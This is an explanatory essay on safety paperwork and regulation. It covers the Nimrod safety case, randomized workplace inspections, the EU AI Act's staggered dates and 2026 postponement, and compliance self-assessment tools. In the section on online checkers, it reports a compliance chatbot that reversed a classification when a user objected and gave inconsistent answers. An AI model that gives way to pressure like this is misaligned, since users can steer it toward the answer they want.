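Outside auditors who tested companies' controls under section 404 often found weaknesses that managers had not disclosed. An outside adviser approved the safety file for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, without reading it. Eighteen months after the file was complete, a Nimrod caught fire in flight and all 14 people on board died. In California, injuries fell at workplaces that the state had picked at random and inspected.

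### How the Nimrod got its safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* describes its core as evidence that an organisation has identified all the risks, put suitable controls in place and will keep checking that the controls work. British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, so that engineers would find potentially catastrophic hazards before an accident.

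The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. Its original design and later modifications left pipes at about 400 degrees in a part of the fuselage where escaping fuel could reach them. On 2 September 2006, over Afghanistan, fuel reached the pipes on Nimrod XV230 and caught fire, most likely after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. The crew could not get to the fire, and the compartment had no fire suppression system.

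The defence secretary appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), calls the safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames three organisations.

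| Organisation | Its task | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | Left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Manage the project, check BAE's work and deal with the remaining hazards | Put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully, and signed off the work |
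| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Give independent advice | Sent a poorly briefed person to the main handover meeting and signed off the work without reading any of the reports |

Some hazards had both labels, so the two percentages cannot be added to give 70%. One such hazard was H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipes, which the ministry's team later rated "tolerable".

### Why the file gave false assurance

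Haddon-Cave traced the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this expected to find little, so they treated the safety case as a form to complete. He concluded that a careful safety case would have led engineers to find and deal with the fire risk, and that XV230 would not have been lost. This is one investigator's judgement, made with hindsight, but it is convincing because H73 was on BAE's list. BAE accepted full responsibility for its own failings in a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

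The file caused false assurance in a strict sense, because it misrepresented the state of the aircraft and the ministry's team relied on it when accepting the work.

The problem went beyond one aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed twelve faults in military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors looked at the process instead of the substance. Few people at the Nimrod's home base had heard of its safety case. A former railway inspector had similarly told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground.

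Little of this came from misreading the regulations. They required an assessment of the hazards, and QinetiQ's sign-off broke the relevant regulations and standards. BAE knew its work was incomplete. Those involved were mistaken about the aircraft rather than the regulations, so a clearer explanation of them would probably have changed little.

### Whether the paperwork displaced safety work

In the speech, Haddon-Cave said that safety cases had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, which suggests that paperwork crowded out safety work. But the chapter of his review on the organisational causes, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes people occupied by cuts and reorganisations. The part of the ministry that maintained aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years, and was repeatedly reorganised while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan.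 Two senior members of the Nimrod team were so preoccupied with the cuts that they gave too little attention to airworthiness and to the safety case itself.

Managers had limited attention, as in the multitask model, but budget targets used it up, and the safety case was one of the tasks that suffered. The chapter's one hint that regulation added to the load is a 1998 report on the Nimrod fleet, which warned that resources were shrinking while operational, financial and legislative demands were not. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

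It is also unclear whether anyone would have spent the £400,000 on examining fuel pipes if the ministry had not paid for a safety case. Without the safety case, the aircraft would have flown with the same hot pipes. The strongest criticism is that the ministry did not get the hazard investigation it paid for.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", to remind their authors not to assume safety, and wanted the armed forces to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for British military aircraft, uses the Nimrod as its example of what can go wrong. The weaknesses have persisted. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, arguments put together after the fact and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise.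 Hawkins recommends that authors look for ways the system may not be safe.

### Safety work and safety clutter

Most organisations never have a disaster that leads to a public inquiry, so researchers have also studied safety paperwork in everyday use. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work, meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the safety of work, meaning the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also prevent injuries. Safety work includes showing that the organisation values safety, proving this to outsiders, writing and following rules, and changing the physical workplace. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much safety work is wasted.

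In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds of safety work and struggled, within their organisations, to change the physical workplace. The professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. The study is good evidence of how they spend their time, but it does not establish that cutting their paperwork would prevent injuries. Line managers' objectives took priority over their advice, so giving them more time might not have helped.

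Rae and other researchers introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018. A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, defines it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that organisations carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. *What is safety clutter*, the notes to a podcast about the paper, mentions several types, including duplication, generalisation and overspecification. Having two forms for the same purpose would be duplication, and applying a rule designed for roof work to every job on a site would be generalisation.

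Safety clutter builds up because organisations find it easier to add safety activities than to remove them. Researchers quoted in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* say that none of the organisations they studied required evidence before adding one. Managers risk being blamed for the next accident if they remove a form, but risk very little by adding a useless one.

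Evidence from a handful of organisations can show how clutter arises, but not how common it is. It is hard to know which activities are clutter, because a check that has never found anything may be useless or may guard against something rare. Researchers could test this by comparing injuries at organisations that removed an activity with injuries at similar organisations that kept it.

### California's random inspections

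If safety rules mostly produce useless work, making firms comply with them should not reduce injuries. This is hard to test because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous to begin with. Injuries also usually fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied 409 single-site firms from this group. They paired each one with the uninspected firm in the same industry and region that was closest to it in number of employees.

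They counted injuries from workers' compensation insurance claims rather than from the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs, and the extra entries can make an inspection look as if it caused injuries.

Relative to the other firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 16%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 40%). The abstract gives these intervals as −0.177 to −0.021 and −0.513 to −0.083, which appear to be logarithms because their midpoints convert to 9.4% and 26%. The reduction seemed to last for at least five years.

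The researchers also looked for harm to the businesses. Levine gave the results to a congressional committee in June 2012.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Up 2.7% | Down 0.5% to up 5.8% |
| Total payroll | Up 0.5% | Down 2% to up 3% |
| Sales | Up 0.2% | Down 8.4% to up 8.8% |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The evidence that inspections did not reduce employment is fairly strong, because the data rule out all but a very small fall. The evidence that they did not reduce sales is weaker, because the data are compatible with a fall of 8%. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

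Levine estimated that one inspection saved about $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. A month earlier, Reinberg (2012), in *OSHA's Safety Tests Protect Workers at Little Cost*, had reported a saving of $355,000, before Levine switched to a newer estimate of what injuries cost. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that all costs fell by 26%. If they fell by only 9.4%, as the number of injuries did, the saving would be about $86,000.

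### Objections and a larger trial

The word "randomized" in the study's title is a slight overstatement. Cal/OSHA chose firms at random, but the researchers did not have its list, so they built their own comparison group. Some firms in that group may have been picked for an inspection that never took place. In its review of the study, the US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as "moderate", although it noted that injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

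Devon Herrick of the National Center for Policy Analysis, a conservative think tank, told Reinberg that the study covered only high-risk firms and so did not justify more inspections elsewhere. The researchers agreed that the result might not apply to other kinds of business.

The same three researchers then studied a federal programme with a proper lottery. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, describes 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of them, so the effect of an actual inspection was about 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per workplace. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).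 The trial found no significant effects on the businesses.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect for the same programme, with 2.4 fewer serious injuries (9%) over five years. The longer period explains little of the difference, because both results imply about five serious injuries a year at a typical workplace. A more likely reason is that, within three years, inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. Those visits make the benefit look smaller than it was, and Arnold Ventures' figure does not correct for them.

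Inspections probably reduce injuries by between 4% and 9%. The effect is modest, but an average federal inspection cost the government only about $3,400. The 2023 paper also calculates that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. Simply visiting those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

### What the checkers looked at

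The Nimrod's manufacturer assessed its own aircraft, and its customer's staff approved the assessment. QinetiQ was nominally independent, but it checked neither the aircraft nor the safety file. In California, inspectors worked for the state, and firms had no say in who inspected them. Inspectors on site could look at machines and working practices as well as records.

Seeing a hazard directly helps, but the Nimrod's checkers did not need to. BAE's own list showed the fire hazard as open and unclassified, so a competent adviser who had never seen the aircraft could have refused to sign. The California study does not separate the effect of inspecting machines from the effect of checking records. Levine suggests that inspections may work by making firms fix violations, giving them information or making them think more about safety.

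The two cases also differ in how people judged whether the checking had worked. The Nimrod team treated a finished file as success, while the California researchers used insurance claims, which firms do not produce to satisfy the safety regulator.

This kind of measurement is possible because workplace injuries are common. A fleet can fly for decades without losing an aircraft to a particular design fault, and the Nimrod's managers took its 30 years of service as proof of safety. When a disaster is rare, the number of past accidents is a poor guide to the risk, so engineers have to reason about failures that have not happened yet. Inspections that reduce everyday injuries would not necessarily catch a rare design fault, which is a good reason to improve safety cases instead of abolishing them.

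Many regulators inspect a company's management system (its procedures and risk assessments) on the assumption that this makes work safer. At an event held by Comcare, an Australian workplace safety regulator, Provan and Rae asked inspectors what evidence they had for this assumption. The American trials do not provide this evidence, because they measured the effect of the whole visit. A regulator could test the assumption by randomly assigning firms to either a document review or a shop-floor visit, then comparing their injury claims.

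## The EU AI Act's staggered dates and the 2026 postponement

An inspector can act only on duties that already apply to a firm. The EU AI Act's duties start on different dates, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the heaviest ones nine days before they were due to begin.

### The timetable since July 2026

The AI Omnibus postponed the dates for high-risk systems and left most others unchanged. The application dates below come from the official text of the Omnibus and the parts of the Act it did not change. The enforcement dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

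| Duty | Applies from | Authorities can act from | Systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans; staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2026 | No extra time |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Models from before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Extra time only for marking AI-generated content, until 2 December 2026 |
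| Bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | No extra time |
| High-risk systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |

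The Commission gives no separate enforcement date for the new bans or the high-risk duties. Authorities have had their enforcement powers since August 2026, so they can act as soon as each ban or duty applies. The exemption for older high-risk systems does not cover systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

### How the dates moved

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2027 for high-risk products. Lawmakers assumed that companies would by then have technical standards to follow and national authorities to supervise them. Member states were supposed to name those authorities by August 2025. *AI Act Readiness*, a set of slides from an event at the Vienna Chamber of Labour (AK Wien), noted that many states had not done so and that many companies were waiting. In March 2026 the European Parliament's research service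 still reported delays to both the authorities and the standards.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, after what the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* calls "intense lobbying". The Commission wanted to link the new start dates to the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead. These apply whether or not the standards are ready, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss.

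The change came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but they disagreed about the list of regulated products, according to a briefing on Mondaq. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that talks failed on 29 April and succeeded on 7 May after nine hours. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the EU published it on 24 July.

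According to the recitals of the Omnibus, keeping the old date when the standards and authorities were not yet in place would have risked significantly raising companies' costs.

The names of the laws add to the confusion. The Commission proposed the AI changes in the same "Digital Omnibus" package as its changes on cookies. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council took the AI changes out and passed them quickly. The rest of the package is still under negotiation. A manager who reads that the Digital Omnibus has passed could easily think that the cookie changes are now law.

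### One retailer with three systems

An invented furniture retailer has 600 employees and annual sales of €100 million. It runs a customer chatbot and an image generator that shows customers a new sofa in a photo of their living room. It built both on models licensed from another company and offers them under its own name, so it is their provider. It also bought a CV-screening tool for its personnel department, which makes it a deployer of that tool.

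The chatbot has been on the retailer's website since 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the retailer has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The extra time for older systems does not apply to this duty, because it covers only the marking of generated content.

A retailer that launched an image generator in May 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark its pictures in a form that software can detect. One that launched in September had to mark them from the first day.

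The new bans also affect the image generator, although nobody designed it to make sexual images. A provider may not sell a system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against them. Some customers will upload photographs of people or type instructions unrelated to sofas, so the retailer needs to test how the generator responds and block the bad results. The recitals list measures such as filters, usage restrictions and a way to report misuse. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices do not cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes.

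The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-screening as an example of a high-risk use. From 2 December 2027 the retailer would have to keep records of the tool's use, tell workers about the tool and show that people oversee it. But if the vendor first sold this version before that date and does not significantly change its design afterwards, the high-risk duties will not apply to it. According to the recitals, the date that matters is the first sale of that type and model, so the duties would not apply even to a company that buys the same unchanged tool in 2029.

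### Treating a proposed delay as law

The postponement had no legal force from 19 November 2025 to 27 July 2026. If a personnel manager at the retailer read in November that Brussels was delaying the high-risk rules, and cancelled preparations because they thought the deadline had gone, they misread the law. They could have caught the mistake by checking the Commission's online timetable, which still listed the old dates while the delay was only a proposal.

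Another manager might have known all this and still decided to wait, betting that the delay would probably pass, which it did. Compliance Kit sells a kit for complying with the Act. Its page *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* (2026) advised companies in early May, "do not bet on a postponement that has not been adopted".

If the retailer needed six months to prepare, it had to start by 2 February 2026. Parliament had not yet adopted its amendments, and the deal was still three months away. A cautious company therefore had to spend the money before it knew whether the deadline would hold. When talks failed on 29 April, a company that had not started preparing had about three months left to do six months of work.

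From outside, the two managers look the same, since neither prepared.

### Treating a partial delay as a delay of the whole Act

Since 27 July, a company could also make the opposite mistake of knowing that the delay is law but thinking it covers everything. If the retailer's managers had rescheduled all three systems for December 2027, they would have been right only about the CV-screening tool. The chatbot would have been in breach since 2 August 2026 if it did not already tell customers that it was a machine, and the image generator would have been in breach since 2 December.

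The maximum fine depends heavily on which rule the retailer breaks. The retailer is a "small mid-cap", a category the Omnibus created for companies too big to count as small or medium-sized. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. For most breaches, a small mid-cap's maximum fine is now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. For the chatbot, that means 3% of €100 million, or €3 million, instead of €15 million. The Omnibus did not extend this lower limit to the bans, where the maximum is still the higher of €35 million and 7% of turnover, so a retailer that ignored the risk of sexual images could in theory be fined €35 million.

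Lawyers and trade bodies appear to have expected this mistake. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warned against "assuming a blanket postponement" in *Digital Omnibus AI*. Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, reminded its members in *AI Act update* (2026) that the transparency duties already applied to many of them. These warnings do not show how many companies made the mistake.

Advisers' summaries contain mistakes, usually because they leave out a condition or an exception. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2026 as the original date for both groups of high-risk systems, while FPF's chart correctly gives August 2027 for products. This mistake is harmless because both dates are now obsolete. Orrick's summary could do more damage because it gives public authorities until August 2030 for "any type of AI system", when the Act allows this only for high-risk systems.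 A town council that relied on it could conclude that its chatbot does not have to tell users that it is an AI for another four years.

### Treating an unenforced duty as no duty

Suppose the CV-screening vendor had added a feature in spring 2025 that guessed employees' emotions from video calls. The eight original bans, which had applied since 2 February 2025, covered emotion recognition at work, with narrow exceptions. The Commission says enforcement of the bans did not start until 2 August 2026. A manager who switched the feature on because no authority could yet act would have been breaking the law for up to 16 months before anyone could fine the company.

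Even then, employees could rely on the ban in national courts, as Paul Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains.

Paul Weiss dates the penalties for the bans to August 2025, a year before the Commission's date. Both dates have a basis in the text. According to the consolidated articles in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the fines on providers of general-purpose models. But the chapter that gives national authorities their supervisory powers did not apply until the general date of 2 August 2026. For a year the law provided for fines while the authorities lacked most of the powers they needed to find a breach, and in many countries the authority did not exist.

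The common practice of calling compliance dates "enforcement" deadlines makes it easier to confuse when a duty begins with when regulators can enforce it. White & Case uses the term for the new high-risk dates, where it is harmless because the duty and the enforcement power start on the same day. For the bans and general-purpose models, the duties start before the enforcement powers, so a reader who relied on enforcement dates would start complying too late.

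Some companies that ignored the bans in that period may have known that the bans applied but assumed that nobody would check, as many websites seem to have done with tracking cookies after the GDPR deadline.

### What the readiness surveys measured

Companies and researchers have published four surveys of how prepared organisations are for the Act, but these may not show how well organisations understand it. Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024) polled decision-makers in the summer the Act came into force. The data company CRIF ran a survey with the consultancy EY and the events organiser Business Circle in 2025, which VIENNA.AT's *New AI Rules* reports. Ethisphere (2026), which sells benchmarking to corporate ethics and compliance departments, surveyed such departments shortly before the postponement. *From Obligation to Specification* reports a small study of practitioners.

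| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 500 business decision-makers who deal with AI and had heard of the Act | How far has your company engaged with the Act? | 48.6% little or not at all | Sells consulting and legal advice |
| CRIF, EY and Business Circle, in VIENNA.AT | Number not stated | What steps have you taken? | 64% few or none | CRIF sells risk data, EY sells advice |
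| Ethisphere | 134 organisations, mostly large | Could you answer a regulator about your compliance team's own use of AI? | 11% "very prepared" | Sells services to compliance teams |
| *From Obligation to Specification* | 15 people who chose to take part | How far has your organisation got? | One had fully put its rules in place | Researchers are designing a compliance tool |

All four have some reason to find companies unprepared, though that does not make their figures wrong. The bigger problem is that they mostly measure whether companies are ready, not whether they have misread the Act. A company can understand the Act and have done nothing about it, or misread it and work hard on duties it does not have.

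In Deloitte's survey, 35.7% of respondents felt well prepared, but only 26.2% had engaged with the Act intensively, so at least 9.5% felt well prepared without having engaged intensively. Some of them may have misread the Act, and others may have been right that it required little of them. The gap is only slightly larger than the survey's margin of error of about 8.5 points. No duty under the Act had started when Deloitte ran the survey, so low engagement did not breach it.

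In CRIF's survey, 73% of companies thought their AI systems needed changing to a high or very high degree, which contradicts CRIF's conclusion that "companies underestimate the AI Act". If the same companies also answered the question about what they had done so far, at least 37% saw a great need for change and had still done little. These companies had not underestimated the Act, and had probably put off the work because the main deadline was a year away.

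Ethisphere asked what was holding back responsible use of AI, and only 2% of respondents named regulatory uncertainty. Far more were worried about inaccurate output and leaks of confidential data. This is mild evidence against the idea that unclear law is the main obstacle, but the question was about adopting AI, not complying with the Act. Some uses that respondents thought riskiest, such as monitoring employees, may be high-risk under the Act. Ethisphere suggests that compliance teams may be deployers without realising it, which would mean they had misread their role, but it did not ask them about this.

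Of the four studies, only the one of 15 practitioners asked when the duties would reach people's projects. It ran from late February to 11 March 2026, when the delay was still a proposal and the main deadline was less than five months away. Most participants expected the duties in one to three years. They may have mistaken the proposal for law, expected it to pass, or worked on medical devices, for which the date was August 2027 even without the delay.

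One participant said the main difficulty was finding capacity for the Act under daily delivery pressure. In this account, ordinary business displaced compliance work, as budget cuts had displaced the Nimrod's safety case. This is one person's answer, but it is the opposite of the claim that compliance displaces everything else.

To measure misreading, a researcher would need to ask questions with right answers. They could describe the furniture retailer's three systems, ask respondents when each duty begins, and compare the answers with the text. They could also ask respondents to explain their answers, which would separate those who had the wrong date from those who had made a forecast.

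### Needed time or a reward for waiting

Supporters of the postponement can point out that public bodies and standards committees, not companies, were late. Without standards, each company would have paid lawyers and engineers to guess what compliance meant, and some would have had to redo the work. Small American companies gained from a similar wait under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because clearer guidance had arrived by the time they started complying.

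The Omnibus also made one kind of safety work easier. Testing a CV-screening tool for ethnic bias may require data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR strictly protects. The Act had given only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis to use such data for this purpose. The Omnibus extended that basis to deployers and to other kinds of AI, where the use is strictly necessary and the company deletes the data afterwards. The retailer could therefore test its tool now, although the law does not require it to.

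Critics object for opposite reasons. Civil-rights groups such as EDRi opposed the proposal, according to Compliance Kit. The legal scholar Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" with the Omnibus, which left those demands in place.

The order of events is the strongest evidence that the EU rewarded waiting. A company that needed six months to prepare and wanted to be safe had started before anyone knew that the date would move. A company that had done nothing saved the money, or at least postponed spending it. Some of the early work was still useful, because fixing a biased tool helps applicants whatever the deadline. But documents written before the standards appear may need rewriting.

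The exemption for older systems strengthens the objection. Because it covers everything first sold before the start date, the delay gave vendors 16 more months to launch products that may never have to meet the high-risk duties. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 could escape them, but the same tool launched in January 2028 could not. The vendor of the earlier tool would also have a reason not to redesign it. If the tool treated older applicants unfairly and fixing it required a significant design change, the fix would make the tool subject to all the duties. The effect may be small, because many vendors update their software too often to keep the exemption for long, and some customers will insist on compliance anyway.

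In the meantime, job applicants go without the Act's protections for longer, though data protection law still applies to the tools that screen them.

On balance, the EU had good reason to move the date, because standards and authorities were missing and companies could not supply them. But the decision came too late to save cautious companies much money, and the exemption gave some products permanent relief instead of a delay. An agreement at the end of 2025 would have cost companies less and given them less room to bet on whether the date would move.

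Fixed dates are easier to understand than dates that depend on whether standards exist, but they could again arrive before the standards and guidance are ready. The Commission does not have to publish its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. If that guidance or the standards are late, companies will remember that those who waited in 2026 were better off.

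## Companies that decide for themselves whether an AI law applies

The furniture retailer could plan for December 2027 only because it knew its CV-screening tool was high-risk. Real companies have to decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk, because no authority classifies AI systems by risk before they go on sale. New York City's law on hiring software leaves a similar decision to employers, and very few of them have published the audits it calls for.

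### Four questions under the AI Act

To work out its duties under the Act, a company has to decide whether its software is an AI system, whether the company is the provider or the deployer, which risk class the system belongs to, and whether an exception applies.

The Act defines an AI system roughly as software that works out from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. A filter that rejects every applicant without a driving licence only follows a rule someone wrote, so it should fall outside the definition. A program that learned from past hiring decisions how to score applicants falls inside it.

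A system's risk class depends mostly on its purpose. The Act bans some uses, classes others as high-risk, sets transparency duties for chatbots and image generators, and requires almost nothing of systems such as spam filters. It does not apply to systems that researchers build and use only for scientific work.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also perform one of four limited tasks.

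| Job the exception allows | Example from recruitment |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting applications into folders by vacancy |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Tidying the wording of a recruiter's interview report |
| Spotting patterns in past decisions, without replacing a person's judgement | Flagging that one recruiter has started to mark more harshly |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating applications |

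The exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants does this, so it stays high-risk even if recruiters review the ranking carefully.

A provider that uses the exception must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, and show it to the authorities on request. If the authorities disagree, the provider has to bring the system into line with the high-risk rules. The provider can also be fined under the Act if it misclassified the system to get around those rules. An authority trying to determine whether a misclassification was deliberate would therefore start with the written reasoning.

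A mistake at an earlier step, such as deciding that the software is not AI, leaves no such record. A company that wrongly thinks it is only a deployer may assume that a vendor has done the testing when nobody has.

### How often companies get stuck

In 2023, appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to sort a sample of business systems into the risk classes of the draft Act. For a large share of them, it could not tell whether they were high-risk. Lawmakers have since changed the wording, and the Commission has drafted guidelines with practical examples, so that result describes an earlier stage of the law.

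Some companies are also unsure of their role under the EU AI Act. In a survey by an Irish law firm, reported in Arthur Cox's *Navigating the EU AI Act*, 25% of respondents did not know whether their organisation was a provider or a deployer, while 61% said deployer and 14% said provider. The respondents would be expected to know, since they worked in IT, data, risk, compliance and legal departments or in senior management, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms 'unclear on AI obligations'* (2025). In 38% of organisations, nobody in the leadership had clear responsibility for overseeing AI.

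Some of the confident answers also look wrong. A company that builds an AI system for its own use is normally its provider, and 28% of respondents said they developed AI in-house. At least 14% therefore built their own AI without calling themselves providers. Another 40% developed tools with outside firms, which can also make a company a provider.

The survey probably exaggerates the confusion. Respondents gave one role per organisation, but the Act assigns roles system by system. A company that had built one tool and bought twenty could reasonably call itself a deployer. For a low-risk system the distinction barely matters, because neither role carries many duties. Neither account of the survey gives the number of respondents.

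Sprinkling Act's *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) gives more alarming figures. The firm, which sells advice on preparing for the Act, judged that 74% of 50 European AI companies had high-risk obligations and found that 96% had no public position on the Act. But it screened them in three days in April 2026, using only public sources such as websites and press releases, and contacted none of them. The Act does not require companies to publish a position, so a company without one may still have classified its systems correctly. The sample also leaned towards health, finance, recruitment and education, where high-risk uses are common. Outsiders can rarely see whether a system does only a preparatory task, so some of the 74% may qualify for the exception.

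The firm also counted 44% of the companies as having unaddressed transparency obligations, although those obligations did not apply until August. The screening is better evidence of how little companies say in public than of how well they understand the law.

### Twelve online checkers

A company without a specialist lawyer can turn to a free online checker. Tao and colleagues looked for such tools the way a software developer might, on Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for customised versions of ChatGPT. They found 45 and kept the 12 that were open to the public, popular, based on the final text of the Act, and able to carry out an assessment rather than only give information. Eight were questionnaires, one of them from the European Commission. Two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as test results or a model's documentation.

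The six invented cases that they ran through the eight questionnaires each represent a main branch of the Act.

| Invented case | User's role | Where it falls under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work | Deployer | Banned |
| CV screening for recruitment | Provider | High-risk |
| Chatbot in an online shop | Deployer | Transparency duties |
| General-purpose model that customers reach over the internet | Provider | Duties for general-purpose models |
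| Email spam filter | Deployer | Minimal risk |
| Model for scientific research only | Provider | Outside the Act |

The resulting 48 reports varied greatly in length, from an average of 46 words for one tool to 1,023 for another.

The researchers measured how definite the reports were by counting the sentences that contained at least one word from a list of 213 hedging words. On average, 65% of a report's sentences did, compared with 13% to 23% in earlier collections of scientific writing, though legal advice is a different kind of text. The Commission's own checker was among the vaguest, at 83%. Some hedging is right, because a duty may depend on a fact that the tool does not have. But the reports often did not separate missing facts from conditions in the law itself, so users could not tell which doubts they could resolve by finding something out.

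A separate score measured whether the reports gave usable instructions. The researchers checked whether each sentence with a word such as "must", "should" or "need" described a step that someone could carry out. For example, "Ask the IT department to store the tool's logs for six months" is an instruction, while "You must keep records of the system's use" only states a duty. In the average report, 84% of these sentences were not instructions. The figure falls to 33% if statements of duty count as advice, so the reports stated what the law required but seldom explained how to comply.

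Ten of the 12 tools dealt with the bans and the high-risk category. The other two were the technical tools, which do not classify systems. The Act's seven articles on high-risk systems deal with risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Only four or five tools covered each article. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered none of them. The two chatbots could discuss all seven, but their answers might depend on how the user phrased the question.

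This is partly a limit of questionnaires. A few questions can establish that a tool screens CVs, but not whether its training data is sound. A provider that promises only to classify a system has done so once its checker names the class. The risk is that the user stops there and never examines things like the training data.

None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. One asked about real-time biometric identification, such as matching the faces of passers-by against a database, and classified any system that did this as banned. The Act's ban covers only police and other law enforcement use in public places, with exceptions. A private company that answered truthfully was wrongly told that its system was banned. It had no way to notice the error, and could continue the questionnaire only by claiming that none of the listed practices applied.

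One of the chatbots wrongly classified a system as banned, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. It also gave both answers to an identical question, depending on which version of OpenAI's model it ran on. The user's objection was correct in this case, but a chatbot that gives way to objections could also abandon a correct answer that the user dislikes. Tao and colleagues warn that users could leave out facts or keep asking until the answer suits them. The resulting professional-looking report would make a strategic reading of the law look like an honest mistake.

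### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose job applicants or to choose employees for promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

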